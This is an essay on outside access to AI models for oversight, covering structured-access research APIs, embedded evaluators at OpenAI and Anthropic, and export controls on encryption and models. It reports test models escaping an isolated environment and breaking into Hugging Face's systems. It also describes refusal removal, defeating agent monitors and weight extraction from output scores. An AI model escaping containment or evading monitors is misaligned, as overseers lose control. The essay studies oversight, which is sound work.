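Interpretability tools add little risk when the person using them already has the weights, but the research behind them can spread more widely. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied how chat models refuse requests, and hobbyists soon used the findings to make versions that don't refuse. Arditi and colleagues argued that publishing added little risk because people could already disable refusals cheaply. This is probably right, though a simpler method can still attract people who would not have used the older ones.

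People who argue for withholding some of this research usually worry more about faster AI progress than about crime. Scientists who understand why a model works may be able to build a more capable one sooner, before anyone knows how to make it safe. This concern has some basis, since the designers of H3, a language model architecture from 2022, tested their ideas on a task from interpretability research at Anthropic. In a 2023 essay, *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded Apollo Research, and Lawrence Chan leaned towards publishing most work and judging the riskier results case by case.

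The main argument against secrecy is that it would hurt oversight more than it would slow progress. Large companies can do interpretability research internally, whereas universities and small groups depend on published methods. Defenders also use the same knowledge, as the Singapore researchers did when they strengthened refusals in Llama 2 and Mistral. Most interpretability findings also seem to have had little effect on how companies build models.

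The case for withholding a finding is stronger when it reveals a specific weakness that also affects closed models. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find faults in similar closed models, where monitoring would make searching them directly harder. A researcher who finds such a fault can tell the affected companies first and publish once they have fixed it, as security researchers do with software bugs.

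## Structured access: outside auditors for closed models

A developer can keep a model's weights private and still let selected outsiders study it. The governance researcher Toby Shevlane named this approach structured access in 2022. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) quotes his description of it as "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The controls should stop people from using the system to do harm, and from modifying or copying the system to get around the controls.

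Companies already controlled their customers' access in this way by offering models through an API, an interface that lets other people's software send requests. Bucknall and Trager wanted to know whether an API could also serve researchers, who often need to do things that ordinary customers can't. They counted which kinds of access published papers had relied on, interviewed AI researchers, and sorted access into five categories:

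- sampling, which means sending inputs and seeing outputs, sometimes with the scores the model gave to other possible words
- fine-tuning the model
- inspecting its weights and activations
- modifying them
- getting background material, such as training data, copies saved during training and related models of different sizes

Some researchers had dropped projects for lack of access, including studies of behaviour that appears only in the most capable models. Others could show that a model had an ability but not explain why, because they knew too little about its training. Most safety tests at the time needed only sampling from the model, preferably after some fine-tuning. Interpretability research needed far more access, since it usually involves reading and changing a model's internals.

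Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API" for trusted researchers with relevant projects. Researchers could use it to fine-tune models, see the scores a model gives to possible next words, and compare related models. Developers would tell them which version they were using and how it was trained, and would keep old versions running so that others could repeat a test.

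### How a research interface works

Suppose a university team wants to find out whether a closed chatbot keeps an internal record of its users' politics. With a full research interface, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The team applies. It describes the project, names its members and lists the access it needs.
2. The developer decides whether to trust the team and whether the project is relevant. If it approves, the members sign confidentiality agreements and get accounts that expire.
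3. The team sends in test conversations and a small program. The program records the activations in one layer and trains a classifier to predict each user's politics from them.
4. The program runs on the developer's machines, next to the weights, and the developer logs what it does.
5. Software or an employee checks the output before the team receives it. The team gets the classifier's accuracy but never holds the weights.

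A legitimate test can fail as early as the second step. Scientists whose data is in the NIH's genetic database can't veto an applicant who wants to check their work, but with a research API, the company under examination would usually decide which projects are relevant.

Even after a team is approved, safety filters can block the dangerous prompts it needs to test, and request limits can leave it with too few answers for reliable statistics. A developer can solve the first problem by supplying a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request, but a dishonest tester could use that model to plan a cyberattack.

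The results can also give away part of the model. A language model scores every word in its vocabulary before choosing the next one, and the last step of the calculation is:

z = W h

Here h is a list of numbers from the last layer, W is a table of weights with one row for each word, and z is the list of scores. The vocabulary may have 100,000 entries, while h has only a few thousand, so every list of scores is a combination of the same few thousand patterns. In a toy model with three words and a single number in h, W might be (2, −1, 3). A prompt that gives h = 1 produces the scores (2, −1, 3), and one that gives h = 2 produces (4, −2, 6). Someone who sees only the scores can tell that they are always in the same proportions, and can infer that h has one number and work out W except for its overall scale.

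In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this idea to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, and OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. The method doesn't recover the earlier layers, which hold most of the weights. Auditors can use the same scores for good purposes, such as comparing two answers that are too unlikely for the model to write. A developer that hides the scores from everyone therefore also blocks some honest research.

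A program that runs next to the weights could leak much more by copying them into its output, much as people smuggled records out of UK Biobank's platform. One defence is to limit the size of the output. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so exporting it under a limit of 10 MB a day would take about 38 years.

The same limit would severely restrict an honest auditor who wanted to export the raw activations. One layer of Llama 3.3 70B produces 8,192 numbers for each token, or about 16 KB, so the auditor could export one layer's activations for only about 600 tokens a day, roughly a page of text. The university team avoids this problem by training its classifier on the developer's machines, but it has to know in advance what to calculate and can't browse the activations for something unexpected.

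Other safeguards include giving each auditor only the access a task requires and using secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that let two parties combine secret material without showing it to each other. In principle, an auditor could use an enclave to run a secret test on a secret model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such tools probably need to become more efficient and easier to operate before companies can use them reliably at scale.

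### How much access is enough

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues published their paper in January 2026 because companies, testers and regulators had no common way to describe an auditor's access. They distinguish between what the auditor can do with the model, what the developer reveals about it, and how much time the auditor gets. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. With more than 20 working days, a tester can design new tests for a particular model, fix the ones that don't work and repeat the rest. But a long assessment takes up the developer's staff time and may delay a release.

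Charnock and colleagues combine the kinds of access into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box | Minimal | A small update, or a model with low risk |
| 2 | Grey-box, such as word scores or some internals | Substantial | A model with much greater abilities than the last |
| 3 | White-box, including fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A very large advance, or a release that depends on the test results |

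They designed the levels partly to interpret European rules. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, but it doesn't require them to hire outside testers. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

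Appendix 3.5 of the Code commits signatories to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. It allows exceptions when a model is no riskier than one already assessed, or when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and not found one. Signatories also commit to giving evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three terms to their three levels of access. If they are right, a company could sometimes satisfy the Code by letting an auditor send prompts and sharing very little other information.

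The Act gives the European Commission stronger powers. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, so the company can't choose a friendly evaluator. It can also demand access to the model through an API or to its source code. Under the timetable lawmakers passed in 2024, the Commission could begin fining developers of these models in August 2026. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with its safety rules, but the developer still chooses the auditor.

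Developers often cite security as their reason for limiting access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to specify those security concerns in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security research institute. They consulted 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and Google supported the project.

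The RUSI report lists seven risks of letting evaluators in:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- tampering with the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of secrets
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

A matrix then rates how serious each risk is for six kinds of access, from ordinary queries to training data and computing systems. For each risk, Hurel and colleagues suggest precautions and assign them to the developer, the evaluator or both. The ratings are experts' judgements, not measured rates of theft or leaks, but they could still be useful in a negotiation. A company that refuses to share word scores could identify the risk that concerns it, and the auditor could offer a precaution. Hurel and colleagues also want developers and evaluators to agree on common terms and security standards and revise them as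 threats change, but their proposals don't oblige developers to grant access.

### From confidential tests to company offices

Until recently, most outside testers of closed models worked remotely and under strict contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes parts of some of these contracts. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish their research. The contracts' definition of confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models and any work testers produced with them. A tester who found something dangerous in an unreleased model therefore couldn't warn the public without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI offered to pay all its testers, though some declined, and payment never depended on the results.

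Testers on these terms could still influence the company. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its attempt to train the model to be as dangerous as possible. Few of them had the equipment to repeat the experiment, but they studied its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the experiment in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. This is the company's own account, but the public audits of DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.3 seem to have had no effect on a developer as clear as the one it describes.

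METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, tried assessing whole companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Four companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' full written reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI internally and how quickly it was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a general report in May after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

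METR designed this exercise to be repeated at regular intervals, whether or not a company is about to release something. A developer may use a powerful model internally long before releasing it, and testing only the finished product cannot prevent harm the model does during that time.

The next step was to put evaluators in the companies' offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They investigated how models under internal testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which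 hosts many open models.

The OpenAI investigators could study the agents' behaviour during the attack, but they couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the Hugging Face attack to argue that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. Such a test could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning.

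In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on 12 September by promising "employee-like access". A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for such arrangements, and the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside testing, outlined its own minimum conditions.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes some of the most detailed recommendations. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and that a company should give a specific reason whenever it refuses a request. The evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information from the reports but not conclusions it disliked, and would have to publish a plan for responding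 to the findings. Serious concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government if nobody resolved them.

### OpenAI's first embedded assessments

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, including Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire, a company that specializes in interpretability. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on the OpenAI statements quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

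| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records and some staff |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to find and correct problems | The models' internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
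| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their full reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |

Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, and a fuller assessment is planned for early 2027. METR and OpenAI have agreed in principle on a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

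Transluce has published its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI supplies the computers and covers the cost of running the models. Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report, and Transluce can take disagreements to the committee.

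The rule on internal models leaves a large gap. Embedded evaluators are supposed to find dangers that arise before release, yet if Transluce finds one in a model that OpenAI never releases, only OpenAI and the committee will learn the details. The 2025 contracts had much the same effect. Transluce's terms improve on them by letting it explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions.

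Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish information based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could publish this if the system's logs showed the gap or if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

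OpenAI's rule is understandable, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of a story. But employees are most useful to an auditor when they know something that isn't in the records, and in those cases Apollo would depend on the company's confirmation. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI also approves a list of staff for Apollo to talk to. If anyone else contacts the assessors, the assessors have to bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

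Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow assignments and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself states that its access is not "employee-like". Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him, called Altman's phrase "just an awkward overpromise". Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the pilot and thought OpenAI had chosen good assessors, but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's promise.

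OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who runs OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models most relevant to the claims they are testing. This is a reasonable defence of a first trial, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access two months earlier.

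By early December, Apollo was complaining about its access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterization.

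The announced plan was much broader than what Meinke describes. Apollo was to assess training, safety tests and internal use, in two stages. But OpenAI had promised only "selected" models and "relevant" training data, which left a lot of room for disagreement. Outsiders can't tell from the announcements which side is right, but they know about the dispute because Apollo had insisted on the right to describe the limits of its work.

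### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to the pledge. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff got company computers, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic gave up the power to veto publication of METR's risk analysis but kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

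METR published work under both the old and the new terms within about two weeks, so the two sets of terms are easy to compare. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

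METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR saw extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

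The deeper access therefore gave METR a much better basis for its conclusions but left the public with less of the evidence. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations. Readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one, and no other group can repeat the analysis. The public was in a similar position in 1993, when five invited experts vouched for the secret Skipjack cipher.

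METR used its independence to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. NPR reports that METR's work on Anthropic's research speed raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build its successors without human help, and that some people called for regulation. Even a heavily redacted report can therefore put pressure on a developer if the auditor can publish its conclusions.

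### Who chooses the auditors

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and with the consulting company Accenture. Including OpenAI's four assessors, six organizations are inside the two companies or preparing to enter them, and METR is on both companies' lists. Anthropic has begun discussions with several others, including Hugging Face.

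Companies choose so few auditors for practical reasons. Very few groups have the skill to evaluate the most capable models, and each extra team needs supervision and adds to the risk of a leak. But the groups that companies pick first gain experience that others can't get, which makes them the obvious choice next time. Companies can also favour auditors they find easy to work with, and auditors know they may lose access if they write a harsh report.

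The number of auditors matters as well as the depth of their access. Suppose that four embedded teams each have a 60% chance of finding a particular fault, while 40 groups with ordinary access each have a 5% chance. If they all search independently, the chance that at least one group finds the fault is:

- four embedded teams: 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%
- 40 outside groups: 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%

These figures are invented, and they overstate the embedded teams' combined chance if those teams think alike. If all four used the same methods and always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be only 60%. But if the only sign of the fault is in the training records, the 40 outside groups have no chance of finding it.

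Commercial ties make independence harder still. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture fits that standard poorly because it earns money from selling Claude, which gives it a reason not to find serious faults in it. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to sell Claude to large companies, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for such evaluations. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work.

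Goodfire's role at OpenAI is also ambiguous. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an audit. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but the possibility of a future sale could still affect what Goodfire is willing to publish about OpenAI.

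OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. These rules can reduce such conflicts, but the company still chooses its auditors. In other industries, governments have dealt with this by sending their own inspectors. Charnock, Williams and colleagues list nuclear power stations, banks and meat plants among the places where evaluators work on site. US law gives inspectors the right to enter all three, and a meat company can't replace an inspector whose findings it dislikes. Governments test some AI models before release, but largely under agreements with the developers.

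If governments lack the staff to audit models themselves, a regulator could choose private auditors from an approved list and collect their fees from the developers. Auditors would then have less reason to write favourable reports to win future work. The regulator could also include groups that companies tend to overlook, such as specialists in consumer protection or labour rights, though these groups might need help from technical auditors.

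### Beyond the weights

Despite these weaknesses, an invited auditor may be able to see information that no download includes, such as what the developer rewarded during training, which warnings staff ignored, and what the model did when the company used it internally. The METR employee who tested Anthropic's monitoring could not have done so with only a copy of Claude, because the vulnerabilities were in the systems around the model.

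Apollo's work on two models shows how an auditor can give up independence in exchange for access. Apollo could publish GLM-5.3's reasoning about later versions without asking Z.ai, but it lacked the transcripts to test whether training had caused that reasoning. At OpenAI, it is supposed to investigate almost the same question, whether training gives models a reason to work against their developers, with access to checkpoints and training data. But OpenAI decides which checkpoints and data Apollo sees, can redact evidence in the report, and is already arguing with Apollo about how much of the training the assessment covers.

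## Export controls on encryption and on AI models

Governments can also decide who may use or study a model, whatever its developer wants. In June 2026 the US government issued an export control order covering two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched them off worldwide. The US used the same kind of law against encryption software in the 1990s. Those controls failed to keep strong encryption inside the country, but they delayed its everyday use.

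### Encryption as a munition

Until the end of 1996, US export law covered strong encryption under the same rules as missiles and tanks. Anyone exporting it needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the NSA. Officials treated posting an encryption program on the internet as an export, because people abroad could download it. In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, but strong products still needed a licence.

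In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away a program called PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), which let anyone with a personal computer send strongly encrypted email. Other people posted it online, and it soon spread abroad. In 1993 federal investigators began looking into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then people all over the world had copies that a conviction wouldn't have removed.

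The rules also treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which includes pages of encryption code, but not a floppy disk containing that code. Zimmermann's supporters took advantage of this by publishing PGP's code as a set of books, which volunteers in Europe scanned in 1997 to rebuild the program.

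### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. The State Department refused permission for both, and he sued with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. According to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024), the trial court held that Snuffle's source code, the version that programmers write and read, was speech protected by the First Amendment. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak, and US courts rarely allow such rules.

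Bernstein's court victories took years and at first changed little for him. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the judge ordered the government in August 1997 to stop enforcing the rules against him or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. Fifteen days later she suspended her order while the government appealed. The appeals court agreed with Bernstein in May 1999, on the narrower ground that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion on 30 September, in its order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), so a larger group of judges could rehear the case.

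They never ruled on it. The government gave way and let Bernstein post his work, which Rozenshtein describes as a settlement. The withdrawn opinion has no legal force, but other courts have cited it. In 2000, a different appeals court also held that encryption source code was protected speech.

On 14 January 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed its rules on exporting encryption. Diffie and Landau (2000) say in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the industry regarded the change as a victory. After a single technical review, companies could sell strong encryption to most private customers abroad. Anyone could post open-source encryption code online if they told the government where to find it.

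### What the controls slowed

Officials pressured academic cryptographers well before the 1990s. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes an NSA employee who warned a professional society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law. The talk went ahead after Stanford's lawyers had considered the matter. The NSA also imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by a University of Wisconsin professor.

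By the 1990s American researchers could usually publish a paper, but they took a legal risk if they posted the working program with it. A colleague abroad who wanted to test the program might have to retype it from a printout or write a new version. This could introduce errors, but it didn't stop research. Schneier (1999), in *International Cryptography*, pointed out that most cryptography conferences took place outside the US, and that studies had found hundreds of encryption products made in other countries. The controls applied to what Americans sent abroad, so they didn't restrict the Israeli cryptographers who attacked Skipjack in 1998.

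Export controls on encryption had much more effect on ordinary software. A company could quickly get permission to export a product with 40-bit keys, so Netscape, which made the leading web browser, produced a strong version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. Many Americans used the weak version too, because it was easier to get.

The export version of Netscape's browser used 40-bit keys, while the American version used 128-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found the key to a session encrypted by the export version in eight days, using spare time on more than 100 computers. At that rate, the same machines would have needed about 1,400 years to search the values of a 56-bit key, which has 65,536 times as many.

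Export-grade encryption outlasted the rules that created it. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted it and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using it.

The controls therefore worked better on large companies, which had products to license and foreign sales to protect, than on people like Zimmermann, who gave their programs away.

### The order of 12 June 2026

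The US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the US, could access Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, then the company's two most advanced models (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The order applied to the company's own foreign employees but not to Americans, who lost access anyway. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, 19 days later.

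Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak. In the demonstration it reviewed, someone asked the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and the model found a few minor, already known ones. Anthropic argued that other public models could do the same, and that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, leading developers could hardly release anything. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had just lost its best products when it gave this account, and outsiders have not seen the government's evidence.

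The order worked at once because every copy of the two models was on computers that Anthropic or its hosting partners controlled. When someone in Paris asks Claude a question, the weights stay where they are, so it isn't obvious that anything has been exported. But the government needed to persuade only one company, which complied and then objected. With PGP, it would have had to find every copy, as it would with GLM-5.3 or any other model whose weights are already public.

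Evaluators were in the same position as customers. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and an order against all foreign nationals would cover the institute's British staff. Evaluators who depend on a hosted model can lose it overnight over a dispute that doesn't involve them, as UK Biobank's users lost their data.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. With such checks, a company could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. Foreign auditors would still lose access, and fewer customers would complain on their behalf.

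### Kimi K3 and the argument over a ban

In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3, intensifying a debate in Washington over whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for alleged distillation, which means training a model on answers from someone else's model. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Another idea was to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

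Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 230 other companies and organizations in a letter opposing broad restrictions. All three have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips that run open-weight models, Microsoft rents out computers and hosts such models, and Meta has published its own. Companies that sell access to closed models have the opposite interest, because free alternatives limit what they can charge.

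Dean Ball of OpenAI called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in better ones, and predicted that a world dominated by them would end with the state providing AI. His point about investment has some force, because a developer has little time to recover hundreds of millions of dollars if a free model catches up in about four months, the lag that Epoch AI measured. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) quotes Ball and replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. It argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread.

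It also favors regulating the companies that host models over controlling exports. Regulating hosts is more practical than trying to recall weights, although the rules wouldn't cover people who run the model on their own machines.

*Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street, asks whether restricting one supplier limits access to a capability or only changes who can get it easily. A ban on Chinese weights would probably stop American companies from using them, but a criminal could still download a copy from a site abroad. The ban could also hurt oversight. Government testers might get an exemption, but a university laboratory would need legal advice before studying a model that was widely used around the world.

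The US government was meanwhile building a system for testing models before their release. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days in advance, and the framework followed in August. It reportedly covers leading closed American models and exempts open-weight ones, but the government hasn't published it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders still didn't know, among other things, which models the framework covers or whether a participating company may share its models with other governments. The second question matters a great deal to Britain's testers.

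Exempting open-weight models seems backwards in terms of risk, because the government can withdraw a hosted model after release, as it did in June, but can't withdraw an open-weight one. Tech Policy Press opposes banning open-weight models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else. The best argument for the exemption is that most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where American officials can't insist on early access. An early-access requirement would therefore fall mainly on American developers of weaker models, which anyone can test after release.

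### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who access a model through a website, app or programming interface. The ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

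The American order in June stopped foreigners from using models that had never left the company's control. China's draft does almost the reverse, regulating the transfer of the technology itself but not that kind of use.

The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, so it wouldn't affect existing copies of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Little will change if Chinese officials grant these licences freely, but if they don't, Western auditors could lose the best open-weight models they have and would have to rely on Chinese companies' hosted services. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

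### How far the comparison with encryption holds

Opponents of controls on weights often cite Bernstein. In 2024 a group of civil-liberties organizations and academics, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, warned the US government that courts might find such controls unconstitutional. Rozenshtein, a law professor who supports open models, thinks these opponents are wrong about the law. The judges protected Snuffle's source code because cryptographers read it to understand one another's ideas. Nobody reads billions of weights that way, and people distribute them mainly so that a computer can run the model.

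He borrows an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr. A person can learn how a padlock works by taking one apart, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. If everything that teaches people about itself were speech, the First Amendment would protect bank robbery as a lesson in how to rob banks.

Interpretability research complicates this a little, because researchers do study weights to learn how a model works, and publish them so that others can repeat the work. Rozenshtein partly anticipates this objection, accepting that weights resemble scientific data in some ways but saying that their main use is still to run the model. He also allows for exceptions, such as publishing weights to protest regulation. Courts can restrict even code that is protected as speech. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing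 it.

His argument is useful to auditors because a paper on interpretability, or the readable code of a program such as circuit-tracer, is much closer to Snuffle than a file of weights is. A government that could lawfully restrict the publication of a large model might therefore find it harder to restrict the methods for studying it. The trained parts of a tool, such as the trillion parameters of Gemma Scope 2, would presumably count as weights.

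The hardware is different too. PGP ran on any personal computer, whereas the largest open-weight models need many specialized processors.

| | Encryption software, 1990s | Hosted model, 2026 | Large open-weight model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a user needs | An ordinary computer | An account | A server with many specialized chips, or money to rent one |
| Can a government stop its use after release? | No | Yes, through the company | Only indirectly, through hosts and chip sales |
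| Can outsiders examine it without permission? | Yes, if they have the code | Only by sending prompts | Yes, if they have the hardware |

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A few companies make nearly all such chips, so a government has far fewer sellers to watch than it had with software. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers increasingly improve models through methods that need less computing power. Chip controls seem to have limited Chinese companies' computing resources, but DeepSeek still produced highly competitive open-weight models.

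Chip controls are also a poor way to separate auditors from attackers. A university in a restricted country may be unable to run a large model for a safety study, while a criminal group can rent computing time under a false name or use someone else's exposed server.

### Weaknesses found with unreleased models

In 2026 AI models began to find flaws in encryption. Anthropic published its first results openly on 28 July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described two attacks that researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme intended to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on shortened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use.

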